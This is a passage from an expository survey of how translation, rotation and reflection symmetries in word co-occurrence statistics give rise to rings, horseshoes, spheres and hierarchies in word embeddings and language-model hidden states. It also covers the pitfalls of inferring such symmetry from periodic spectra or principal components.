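Here aᵣ and bᵣ are the two words' values for attribute r, and βᵣ = ½ log[(1 + sᵣ)/(1 − sᵣ)].

Apart from the constant list, each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is either a wave over the year or an attribute list. A wave takes the same value for every combination of attributes. An attribute list is +1 for words that have the attribute and −1 for words that lack it, whatever the season. Each wave sums to zero over the year, so its inner product with any attribute list is zero. The seasonal and attribute subspaces are therefore orthogonal, and the circle is the same as in the model without attributes.

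However, the seasonal circle may not be among the leading eigenvectors. The yearly eigenvalue is about N × 2ᵈ × a²/4, and that of an attribute is N × 2ᵈ × βᵣ. For a seasonal rhythm that makes words 63% more common at their peak, a²/4 is 0.1. An attribute with sᵣ = 0.1, which raises co-occurrence by only 10%, has the same eigenvalue. This fits the full Wikipedia table, where broad topics dominate. The ring formed by the months alone is unaffected, because centring removes the attributes they share.

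The separation is exact only if every attribute is equally common in every season. This fails if, for example, words about sport cluster in summer, because the attribute list then overlaps with the yearly wave. Words missing at random do much less harm. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, studied the binary attributes alone. In a simulation with twelve attributes, they kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the table, and the embeddings still solved analogies very well. Their proof requires only that the remaining words greatly outnumber the attributes.

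Neither model covers nested categories, such as poodles within dogs within animals. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also uses a kernel for these, but measures distance along the branches of WordNet, a database of English words arranged in a tree of categories. Average co-occurrence is above chance for words close together in the tree and falls quickly towards chance as the distance grows.

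### Analogies that survive deletion

Researchers had seen this kind of robustness before, in analogies. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, asked whether word2vec has to be trained on sentences that mention both Lisbon and Portugal to learn that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. For each type of relation, they removed every sentence containing both words of a known pair from a 3-billion-word collection of web text and trained new embeddings on the rest.

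In the harshest version, they removed every sentence with any two words from the relation's whole list. This comes closest to deleting all the month pairs. Removing sentences also makes the words rarer, so they replaced each lost sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the two words. Accuracy fell, but far less than one might expect:

| Analogies | All sentences | After removal and replacement |
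|---|---|---|
| Google test set, average of six relations | 51.9% | 42.7% |
| BATS test set, average of twenty relations | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4% | 33.6% |
| Family (king, queen, man, woman) | 91.1% | 72.9% |
| Nationalities (Greece, Greek) | 86.4% | 83.1% |

Many of the new mistakes were near misses. In the milder version without replacement, the embeddings ranked Barcelona first, Valencia second and Madrid fifth as completions of "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to". Chiang and colleagues suggest that embeddings learn features of each word separately, such as being a busy European city with government buildings, and that the relation follows from these features.

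Korchinski and colleagues explain this using the eigenvalues of their binary model. With d attributes there are 2ᵈ words, and the attributes' eigenvalues are also of order 2ᵈ. Deleting all pairs that differ only in gender, for example, changes 2ᵈ entries, one for each word. They bound the norm of this change by roughly √(2ᵈ). For eight attributes, that is 16, compared with eigenvalues of order 256. The bound is loose, because a change with only one entry per row can't have a norm larger than its largest entry. Unlike the 144 month entries, the deleted entries grow in number with the vocabulary, but with only one in each row, they barely change the eigenvectors.

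They also deleted the analogy pairs from a Wikipedia table of 10,000 words, and accuracy fell very little. As with the months, the result depends on the embedding dimension. In very high-dimensional embeddings, the deletion brings in extra noisy eigenvectors, and the analogies eventually fail.

The loss may be smaller in this test partly because the methods differ. Korchinski and colleagues changed entries in a finished table, while Chiang and colleagues removed whole sentences, including the information they contained about other words. The month experiment also edited the table, although Karkada and colleagues liken it to removing all sentences in which two months appear together. Removing those sentences would eliminate "the ski season runs from december to april", but the edited table keeps that sentence's links between "ski" and both months. Removing the sentences would therefore be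 a harder test of the ring, and the results for analogies suggest that the ring would survive with some damage.

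## Open timelines, maps and spheres

Historical years, places on a map and stars in the sky can have translation symmetry even though they don't form a ring. On a timeline with this symmetry, the eigenvectors are still waves, but their frequencies and phases depend on where the line ends.

### What the ends of a line do

On a line the table is Toeplitz. Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, but the last entry drops off instead of returning at the front. For three consecutive years with C(0) to C(2) equal to 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the table is:

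| | 1900 | 1901 | 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1901 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1902 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

Multiplying the constant list (1, 1, 1) by this table gives (1.9, 2.2, 1.9). The middle sum is larger because the middle year has close neighbours on both sides. On a ring, all three sums would be equal. Here they differ, so the constant list is not an eigenvector, and centring changes some of the other eigenvectors as well as removing the average.

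The table stays the same if we reverse the order of the years. Any eigenvector whose eigenvalue is not repeated must therefore be even (the same on both sides of the middle) or odd (opposite in sign on the two sides). The middle of the range thus fixes the phase of each wave, which would be arbitrary on a ring.

### The exponential kernel on a line

Karkada and colleagues solved the case where co-occurrence falls off as exp(−distance/σ) on a line from −1 to 1. They let the points lie so close together that sums become integrals. Multiplying a list f by the table then gives

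u(x) = ∫ exp(−|x − y|/σ) f(y) dy, with y running from −1 to 1

This becomes easier to handle if we differentiate it twice. Away from its peak, the second derivative of the exponential is the exponential itself divided by σ². At the peak, where y = x, the slope jumps from 1/σ to −1/σ, which adds a term in f(x):

u″ = u/σ² − 2f/σ

Rearranging gives f = (u − σ²u″)/2σ, so a second-order differential operator undoes the multiplication by the table. If f is an eigenvector, then u = λf, and the equation becomes

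f″ = −k²f, where k² = (2σ/λ − 1)/σ²

The solutions are sin(kx) and cos(kx), with eigenvalue

λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²)

This is the formula for a ring with closely spaced points, except that k now measures radians per unit of length. On a ring of length 2, k must be a multiple of π because the wave has to repeat after one trip around, whereas on a line the two ends determine k.

At the right-hand end every other point lies to the left, so a small step to the right increases the distance to all of them at once. Every contribution to u then shrinks at the rate 1/σ, which means that u′(1) = −u(1)/σ. For an odd mode, sin(kx), this gives k cos k = −(sin k)/σ, or

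tan k = −σk

Centring leaves the odd modes alone because they already average zero. An even mode, cos(kx), has the average (sin k)/k, and centring subtracts it. The eigenvector equation also gains a constant, u = λf + α, because centring removes the average of u. Putting f = cos(kx) − (sin k)/k into the differential equation gives α = −λσ²k sin k. The condition at the end then becomes

tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²)

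Both equations need a numerical solution. For σ = 0.5, where co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over a quarter of the line, the first four modes are:

| Mode | k | Cycles along the line | λ | Share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (odd) | 2.29 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 2 (even) | 3.47 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 3 (odd) | 5.09 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 4 (even) | 6.48 | 2.06 | 0.09 | 7% |

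None of the waves completes a whole number of cycles, and no two share an eigenvalue. The slow waves come first, as they do on a ring with this kernel.

### Horseshoes

Plotting the first mode against the second gives a horseshoe. In the example, the middle of the line lies at (0, 0.53). The two arms are widest at (±0.60, −0.31), about two thirds of the way from the middle of the line to its ends, and then turn inwards, ending at (±0.45, −0.41). They turn because the condition at the ends gives u′(1) and u(1) opposite signs, so every odd mode is moving back towards zero at the end of the line.

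As the decay slows, the turn moves closer to the ends. In the limit of no decay, k is π/2 for the first mode and π for the second. Since cos πx = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2), the horseshoe opens into an arc of a parabola.

Statisticians knew this horseshoe shape long before anyone plotted word embeddings. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace it to David Kendall's work on dating archaeological finds around 1970. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect, and ecologists often see it when they compare the species found at different sites. Around one lake, for example, the sites were ordered along the horseshoe by their distance from the water.

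Their own data were the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They defined the distance d between two members as the share of votes on which they disagreed. Because small distances are more trustworthy than large ones, they replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which levels off as d grows. Multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of dissimilarities into a map, then produced two horseshoes, one for each party. The order of members along them mostly agreed with published ratings of how liberal each member was.

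To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues solved the exponential kernel on an interval. Their equations for the modes are the two above with σ = 2, so Karkada and colleagues' result for a line extends a calculation from 18 years earlier. A single left–right order is enough to produce the bend in the horseshoe, and the bend doesn't represent a second political issue that divides the extremes from the centre.

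Geneticists have to guard against the same mistake. In many species, nearby populations are genetically more alike than distant ones. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes how this alone creates periodic patterns in maps of principal components, which obscure the traces of real migrations. Novembre and Stephens pointed out the problem in 2008.

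### The years 1700 to 2020

Historical years are the best-tested example of an open line in text. Karkada and colleagues plotted the co-occurrence of years in Wikipedia against the number of years between them. The averages follow an exponential plus a constant, which is needed because M* takes negative values and an exponential can't. The constant doesn't matter because centring removes it.

For the years 1700 to 2020, plots of one principal component against another show the predicted Lissajous curves with non-integer frequencies, except for kinks at the two world wars. The hidden states of Gemma 2 2B form a similar curve for prompts of the form "In the year x". Earlier studies of language models plotted ordered sequences in three dimensions and described the curves as "rippled". In this account, the ripples are the higher modes, which add smaller, faster waves to the horseshoe.

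The curve ends at 1700 and 2020 because Karkada and colleagues chose that range, not because those years are historically special. They report that other ranges give qualitatively the same shape. If they had plotted only 1800 to 1900, those two years would have been at the tips of the horseshoe. Changing the range changes the principal components, which depend on the years included, but not the distance between the embeddings of 1850 and 1860, which depends only on the kernel.

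### Reading dates off a curve

Gurnee and Tegmark showed in 2024 that a linear probe can recover the dates of events and the coordinates of places from a language model's hidden states. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, with weights fitted to known examples. Its success might suggest that the model stores time along a straight direction. But a probe can also read a date off a curve made of waves, because waves can add up to a straight line:

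x = (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − ...), for x between −1 and 1

The least-squares probe computes this series as far as the available frequencies allow. It doesn't matter that the higher modes are weak, because the probe can give them larger weights. The error is whatever the missing terms would have contributed. With R frequencies, the relative squared error is

(6/π²) × (1/(R + 1)² + 1/(R + 2)² + ...)

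which is less than 6/(π²R). One frequency leaves 39% of the variance in x unexplained, two leave 24%, five leave 11% and ten leave 6%.

Karkada and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for periodic lattices in any number of dimensions D, if the eigenvalues fall as frequency rises. With r principal components, the squared error is at most of order r^(−1/D). The number of waves with frequencies up to R grows as R^D, so r components reach frequencies of about r^(1/D). Only waves that run exactly along an axis help recover the coordinate on that axis. Halving the squared error therefore takes about four times as many components on a map, compared with twice as many on a timeline.

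The bound overstates the error for an open line. On a ring, x has to jump from 1 back to −1 at the seam, and smooth waves reproduce a jump poorly, but a line has no seam. With the line's own modes and σ = 0.5, the first component leaves 8% of the variance unexplained, the first three leave 1.7% and the first five leave 0.6%. When the number of components r is large, the squared error falls as 1/r³ instead of 1/r.

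Karkada and colleagues tested the read-out on Wikipedia embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the other 60. As they added components, the error on the fitted years fell at about the rate of the bound. The error would have been much lower for a perfectly symmetric line, so irregularities in the counts may limit the probe's accuracy more than missing frequencies do.

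With 60 components, the probe has as many weights as training years, so it fits those years exactly, but its error on other years rises sharply. Penalizing large weights removes this peak in error. A perfect fit to the training years is therefore not evidence that the embeddings encode time well.

### Grids and maps

On a grid that wraps around in both directions, the eigenvectors are plane waves, cos(k·x) and sin(k·x). Each wave has a frequency in each direction and is constant along parallel lines. If the kernel decreases with distance, the lowest-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues.

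A map has edges, and the modes have no simple formula there when co-occurrence depends exponentially on straight-line distance. Karkada and colleagues therefore computed them numerically for grids of 4 × 4 and 31 × 31 points. The leading components reproduce the middle of the grid but distort its edges, and cross-sections through the finer grid have the horseshoe shape. Other researchers had seen similar distortions in language models given random walks on a grid in their prompt. Karkada and colleagues suggest that those models count co-occurrences within the prompt, but they didn't test this.

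For a real map they used the 48 contiguous US states. They measured the distance d between the centres of two states in degrees, shrinking differences in longitude to allow for the narrowing of the meridians, and assumed the kernel

10 exp(−d/20)

The factor 10 only sets the overall scale and doesn't affect the eigenvectors. It can't be a real value of M*, which never exceeds 2. Karkada and colleagues chose both numbers by eye and found that the modes hardly depend on them.

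They then drew each mode as a coloured map of the states and compared the theory with Wikipedia embeddings, Gemma 2 2B, and EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that turns whole texts into vectors. In all of them the leading modes vary slowly across the country. Wikipedia embeddings with few dimensions match the geography better than those with many, which fits the earlier finding that a moderate number of dimensions filters out noise.

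This is weaker evidence than for months or years. Karkada and colleagues don't plot the co-occurrence of states against distance, and they compare the maps by eye. The modes barely depend on the kernel's parameters, so the agreement doesn't test the exponential form either. The agreement does suggest that nearby states co-occur more than distant ones and that this pattern is strong enough to dominate the embeddings. The Gram matrices also contain similarities between states that are unrelated to distance.

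### From circles to spheres

The night sky has no edges. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them, rotating the sky leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, just as shifting the calendar leaves the month table unchanged. Storan and colleagues show that the table's eigenvectors are then spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines.

Spherical harmonics come in degrees ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with 2ℓ + 1 independent functions in each. The degree 0 function is constant, and centring removes it. The three functions of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z of a point on the sphere, so plotting them against each other gives the sphere. The five functions of degree 2 include xy and x² − y². The function x² − y² is also the height of the saddle that the months form.

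All functions of one degree share an eigenvalue. If t is the cosine of the angle between two objects, it is

λ_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1

where P_ℓ is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ. For example, P₁(t) = t and P₂(t) = (3t² − 1)/2. A kernel equal to t gives λ₁ = 1/3 and zero for every other degree, so the embedding is a plain sphere. A kernel with a sharper peak adds higher degrees, which bend the sphere into further dimensions.

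The result is exact for a sphere filled evenly with words. Stars and constellations are spread unevenly, so Storan and colleagues gave more weight to objects in sparse parts of the sky.

### A sky map in language models

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found a spherical representation of the sky before there was a theory to explain it. They chose 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 other objects such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 prompts about nearness in the sky, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the hidden states of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

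For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the leading principal components to positions on the unit sphere. They left out one object at a time and predicted its position from the rest. In six of the seven models, the predictions were clearly better than chance. At their best, the predictions explained 65% to 85% of the variance, with a median error of 12° to 21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the map usually puts an object in or near the right constellation.

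A flat star chart might have produced similar scores, since its coordinates correlate with those of the sphere. The two differ at the chart's seam, where right ascension (the sky's version of longitude) jumps from 360° to 0° and separates objects that are neighbours in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no contribution from right ascension to the distances between hidden states in the top eight components. They also found no consistent link between a star's distance from the centre of the sphere and its real distance from Earth.

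The sphere depends heavily on the prompt. With general prompts such as "X was cataloged by", it almost vanished from the top eight components and was weak even in the top 32. It is also much coarser than the coordinates the models can give. When asked for coordinates, models that reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so too, although it was the one model without a clear sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open what the models use the sphere for and whether co-occurrence explains it.

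Storan and colleagues studied the second question using the same hidden states. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the leading components come in the predicted order. The first four are mostly degree 1, the next four mostly degree 2, and degree 3 follows. Degree 1 should fill only three components, but one direction among the first four mainly separates stars from constellations. Five of the seven models show this ordering. Mixtral-8x22B is borderline, and gpt-oss-120b has no clear order.

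The objects fit the symmetry much less closely than months do. In Mistral, the angle between two objects explains 49% of the variation in the Gram matrix, compared with 87% for the month table of text8. Across the five models with the ordering, the share ranges from 40% to 58%. Other information about the objects must account for much of the rest.

### Star guides and the effect of corpus size

Hidden states alone can't show that the sphere comes from co-occurrence, so Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in text. In text8, a general corpus, how often sky objects co-occur has almost no correlation with how close they are in the sky (0.01), partly because names such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually mean something else.

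They tested 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which the correlation was significant at the 5% level. The correlations in these four ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. These books direct the reader from one object to the next across the sky. Together they contain only 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to count. About one book in 24 would pass by chance, so four are unlikely to be a coincidence.

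Storan and colleagues then compared the embeddings from the four books, and the hidden states of Mistral, with spherical harmonics at the objects' true positions. The scores are average cosines per object, and the shuffled scores come from assigning objects to random positions:

| | Mistral Large 2 | Four star guides |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 188 | 39 |
| Degree 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Degree 1, shuffled | 0.12 | 0.22 |
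| Degree 2 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Degree 2, shuffled | 0.17 | 0.27 |

They chose only books whose co-occurrences already follow the layout of the sky. This makes some success likely, because such co-occurrences tend to give at least a rough sphere. The result therefore shows that texts with the necessary statistics exist, but not that they are typical of writing about astronomy. The evidence for degree 2 is weak, since 5% of the shuffles scored above 0.35.

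Storan and colleagues simulated larger collections of text to test whether the small size of the books could explain why their sphere is so much rougher than Mistral's. They assumed that the kernel they had fitted to the books was exactly right, drew random counts for every pair of objects, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times for each size. At the books' own size, 90% of the simulated scores for degree 1 lay between 0.27 and 0.56, so the real score of 0.55 is near the top of that range. The average simulated score reached Mistral's 0.92 with between 32 and 64 times as much text, or roughly 4 to 8 million words.

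A large model could easily have read that much about stargazing. The simulation shows that noise in the counts is enough to explain the gap if the kernel is right, but it can't show that Mistral's sphere arose from such texts. The comparison is also uneven, because Mistral's score comes from the best three-dimensional space within its first four components, while the books' score comes from their first three components. The prompts given to Mistral were also about nearness in the sky, whereas the theory of word embeddings has no prompts.

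### Chords and reflections

Some sets of concepts have reflection symmetries as well as shift symmetries. In music, transposition moves every note of a chord by the same interval, and inversion turns the chord upside down, which changes major into minor and minor into major. Together they give 24 operations on the 24 major and minor triads. For any two triads, exactly one of these operations takes the first to the second.

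Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur within three places of each other in Bach's 371 chorales. A table with all 24 symmetries has only 19 free values, compared with 300 in an arbitrary symmetric table, yet it explains 82.2% of the variation (R²). Without the reflections, the table has 26 free values and explains 83.0%, so including them barely reduces accuracy.

The theory predicts two rings of equal radius in each plane, one for major and one for minor chords. In the leading plane the frequency is k = 5, so each semitone moves a chord 150° around its ring. A fifth is seven semitones, so it moves a chord 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and each ring is a circle of fifths. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions is 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords.

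### Hierarchies

In a tree of categories such as animal, bird and owl, the symmetry consists of swapping two branches that leave the same node, if the tree branches evenly and co-occurrence depends only on distance along the branches. No shift or rotation moves every category to its neighbour.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* derives the eigenvectors for binary trees with this symmetry. Some depend only on a word's level in the tree. Each of the others corresponds to one branching point, with opposite values on its two branches and zero everywhere else. If co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the eigenvectors for broad splits have larger eigenvalues than those for fine splits. In a small tree of organisms, the leading split separates plants from animals. The next two splits, flowers from trees and birds from fish, share an eigenvalue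 because they are at the same level.

These eigenvectors look more like steps than waves, so they separate words into groups instead of placing them along a curve. The splits go from broad to fine, and the same order appears in word2vec embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

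## What a ring or a periodic spectrum does and does not establish

So far the argument has run from text to geometry. Inferring a symmetry in the text from a ring or some other regular pattern is riskier, because other causes can produce similar patterns. We also can't tell from a ring what a model does with it.

### Spikes that come from frequency

Numbers show the problem well. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, treated the embeddings e(n) of the numbers 0 to 999 as a signal that changes as n increases. The power of a wave with ν cycles per number is the squared length of

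F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, 1, ..., N − 1

where N is 1,000. This power has spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues found the spikes in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in two classic sets of word embeddings, GloVe and FastText.

Co-occurrence could explain the spikes if numbers with the same last digit tend to appear near similar words. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. In one version of the text, they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequency of each number. This removed any link between a number and the surrounding text, but the spikes remained almost unchanged.

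A count of how often each number occurs has the same spikes, presumably because writers favour round numbers. The spikes can therefore come from frequency alone.

M* leaves out word frequency. In the randomized text, the ratio of co-occurrence to chance with any given word is the same for every number, so all numbers would have the same row in M* and the same embedding, apart from sampling noise. The spikes in the trained models must therefore come from something that the theory of the ring doesn't include.

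Differences in word frequency could also give the months a periodic spectrum without a circle. Suppose a text mentions summer months more often than winter ones, and the embeddings have one direction that reflects how common a word is. The spectrum would then have a spike at one cycle a year, but the months would lie on a line, with April and October in the same place. The spectrum sums power over all directions, so it can't distinguish a line from a circle.

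### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result. They compared a Transformer, the attention-based design behind most current language models, with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory:

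| Model | Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | original | 85 |
| Transformer | at most one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Transformer | numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 29 |
| Transformer | every number replaced at random | about 0 |
| word2vec | original | 29 |
| LSTM | original | about 0 |

All six have the spikes, and the LSTM has more power at period 10 than the Transformer trained on the same text. A κ of 85 means the classifier gets about 87% of last digits right. Without the links between numbers and their surroundings, it gets only the 10% expected from guessing. Co-occurrence therefore matters a lot for this geometry, but this can't be seen from the spectrum.

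A theorem in the same paper explains how one can occur without the other. Sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T, and let Φ be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, ..., (T − 1)/T. If T divides N, then Φ/N is the average squared distance between the class averages and the overall average. The power therefore measures how far apart the averages are, but not how widely each class spreads around its average.

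If Φ is zero, all the class averages coincide, so no linear classifier can sort every number correctly. Perfect separation therefore requires power at period T. Fu and colleagues state that no linear classifier can even beat chance when Φ is zero, which is slightly too strong. If the even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and the odd ones at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but a cut at zero sorts four of the six correctly.

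Power at period T doesn't guarantee separation, however. To prove this, Fu and colleagues placed the numbers on a line at

e(n) = Ar + Bm

where r is the remainder and m is the number of complete blocks of T before n, so that n = r + mT. The power Φ depends only on A. Take T = 10 and A = 1. If B is 0.001, all numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.1, those ending in 4 lie between 4 and 4.1, and so on, and a linear classifier makes no mistakes. If B is 10, then e(n) is simply n, and the last digits alternate along the whole line. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut a line into at most ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9% right. Yet Φ is the same in both cases.

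In the second case, the power at period 10 doesn't stand out as a spike, because a straight line has power at all frequencies. Noise gives a clearer example of a spike without separation. Suppose even numbers are at 0.1 and odd numbers at −0.1, with random noise of standard deviation 1 added to each. With 1,000 numbers, the power at period 2 is about eleven times that of a typical other frequency. But the best cut sorts only 54% of the numbers correctly, because the classifier sorts each number by its own value, while the spectrum pools all 1,000 values.

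In the LSTM, the variation within each class hides the differences between classes. The within-class variance is also 8,569 times larger in one direction than in another. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, this ratio fell to 1,048 and κ rose to 39.

They leave open whether the same gap exists for months and weekdays. Word embeddings have one vector per month, so there is no variation within a class. In a language model, the hidden state for "Monday" differs from sentence to sentence, and the averages could form a ring even if the states for different days overlap a great deal.

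### Waves that come from smoothness

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with principal component analysis. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that the method can produce waves from data that contain none. This happens if the data vary smoothly in time or space, or if they consist of one brief signal that occurs at slightly different times. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, compare the method to a filter that keeps only slow changes. Very different data can look alike after this filtering, so the components are weak evidence of what produced the data.

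An example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how such waves arise. Suppose that many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped burst z(t), but the response of neuron i has the size aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activity is then approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The first component resembles the burst, and the second resembles its slope, which is positive and then negative. The next term in the approximation adds the curvature, which changes sign twice. Plotted together, the components look like waves of increasing frequency, although each neuron fired only one burst.

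The principal components of a random walk in many dimensions are also waves. On average, the squared distance between two points on the walk depends only on the number of steps between them, so the walk has the same symmetry as a timeline. Smoothness and translation symmetry can therefore be compatible explanations. The symmetry implies smoothness if the kernel falls gradually with distance, but many smooth arrangements lack the symmetry.

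A ring in calendar order shows that neighbouring months have similar embeddings and that December is close to January. Showing that the same rule holds throughout the year requires testing more specific predictions.

Paired components help distinguish a symmetric ring from phantom oscillations. On a symmetric ring, two components share each frequency. In phantom oscillations, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes them, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found a pair in a network trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. The network's first two components both have 35 cycles and form a circle. The third has 8 cycles, and plotting it against the first doesn't give a circle. The components for the months in text8 also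 share frequencies in pairs, though the eigenvalues of the first pair are far from equal.

Pairs distinguish a ring from a line, but a closed loop that is only roughly symmetric will have approximate pairs too. The radii are more informative. Smoothness predicts only that slower waves have larger circles, whereas a known kernel predicts how much larger. Suppose the first circle is 1.55 times as large as the second. For an exponential kernel, this implies a decay distance of two months, and the first circle must then be 2.08 times as large as the third. With a bell-shaped kernel it would be 3.2 times as large. (The diagonal of the table can shift all the eigenvalues, so in practice one more number has to be fitted.)

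Shuffling the month labels, as Storan and colleagues did for text8, destroys both smoothness and symmetry, so the high score against shuffled labels rules out a chance arrangement but not one that is smooth without being symmetric. They also compared individual table entries with the average at each separation, which tests symmetry more directly because a smooth but irregular table would do worse. An even stricter test would fit the kernel on one half of a text and predict the radii and angles in the other half.

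### The same statistics, another shape

The inference can also fail in the other direction, since a symmetric text doesn't always produce a ring. Prieto and colleagues showed this with artificial data. They gave twelve features a cyclic pattern of correlations and trained autoencoders to compress them into fewer dimensions. An autoencoder without a ReLU always kept the strongest principal components. One with a ReLU changed its arrangement as the number of dimensions grew:

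| Dimensions | Arrangement with a ReLU |
|---|---|
| below 6 | circular structure, as without a ReLU |
| 6 to 10 | opposite pairs |
| 12 | all features perpendicular |

In an opposite pair, two features that rarely occur together point in opposite directions along one line. If the first is present, the reconstruction of the second is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so six lines are enough for twelve features. The arrangement fails only when both features of a pair are present and cancel out.

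The ring uses smaller weights than separating the features with a ReLU. Its squared weights add up to roughly the number of dimensions, whereas the ReLU solution requires a total of about twelve, one for each feature. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, therefore favours the ring. The autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text use both mechanisms. In one with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder can recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others require the ReLU.

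Month vectors can have the full symmetry of the calendar whether they form a ring, form opposite pairs or are all perpendicular to one another. If each month points opposite to the month six places away and is perpendicular to the rest, the Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal, −1 at distance six and 0 elsewhere. This matrix is circulant, with an eigenvalue of 2 for k = 1, 3 and 5 and 0 for the other frequencies. If all the months are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1. The symmetry determines the Fourier modes, but the training objective determines how much weight each mode gets. The absence of a ring is therefore not evidence that the text lacks the symmetry.

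A projection chosen to show a ring can produce one even when the months have no cyclic structure. If the twelve month vectors are perpendicular to each other, plotting them along the yearly sine and cosine directions still gives a perfect circle. Fitting the plot to the months in alphabetical order also gives a circle, because twelve perpendicular vectors can be projected onto any arrangement. A circle is better evidence if it appears in the leading components without any use of the calendar, or if a probe fitted to some months correctly places the others.

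### Circles that a task requires

Some circles appear even when the inputs are uncorrelated. To explain them, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as an angle or a latitude, that one can read off with a weighted sum. If a network's calculations require the sine and cosine of an angle, plotting the two against each other gives a circle, whatever the statistics of the inputs.

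They demonstrated this with modular addition and with a task about the 1,000 most populous US cities. In the second task, a small network learned to output the direction of one city from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence carried no information. The network still learned a map. A linear probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of others with R² = 0.98.

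The networks also relied on these values. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the other dimensions (over 90% of the total) with averages, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on the map and from 100% to 94% on modular addition. When they removed only the value-coding directions, accuracy fell to 22% on the map and 3% on modular addition.

The periods can also come from the task. Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition. When the models added numbers of up to six digits in base 10, classifiers could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the divisors were 3, 5 and 15.

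Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. It does for the months, which favours the explanation from text statistics. But this match doesn't exclude value coding, since both could contribute to the circle. The distinction is also less clear for a language model than for the map network, because the words that follow "January" are both its neighbours in the text and what the model learns to predict.

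### Seven points or a continuous dial

The symmetry argument fixes only seven points for the weekdays, because the table contains only whole-day distances. Plots usually include a smooth curve through these points, but the argument doesn't support reading the curve as a dial, with the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday meaning something like midnight.

The gaps between weekdays can be filled in more than one way. A wave with one cycle a week and a wave with eight cycles a week have the same values on all seven days. Halfway between two days, the first gives a point between them on the circle, while the second gives a point on the opposite side. The slower wave is the natural choice, but the weekday counts don't require it. The curve for the 365 calendar dates is different because the text contains words for the points between the months.

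Two studies seemed to show that the ring works like a dial, with meaningful positions between the days. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" move the hidden state of a weekday towards the previous day, and that later times move it towards the next. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the hidden states for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the hidden state along this curve, the model's answers changed smoothly from one day to the next.

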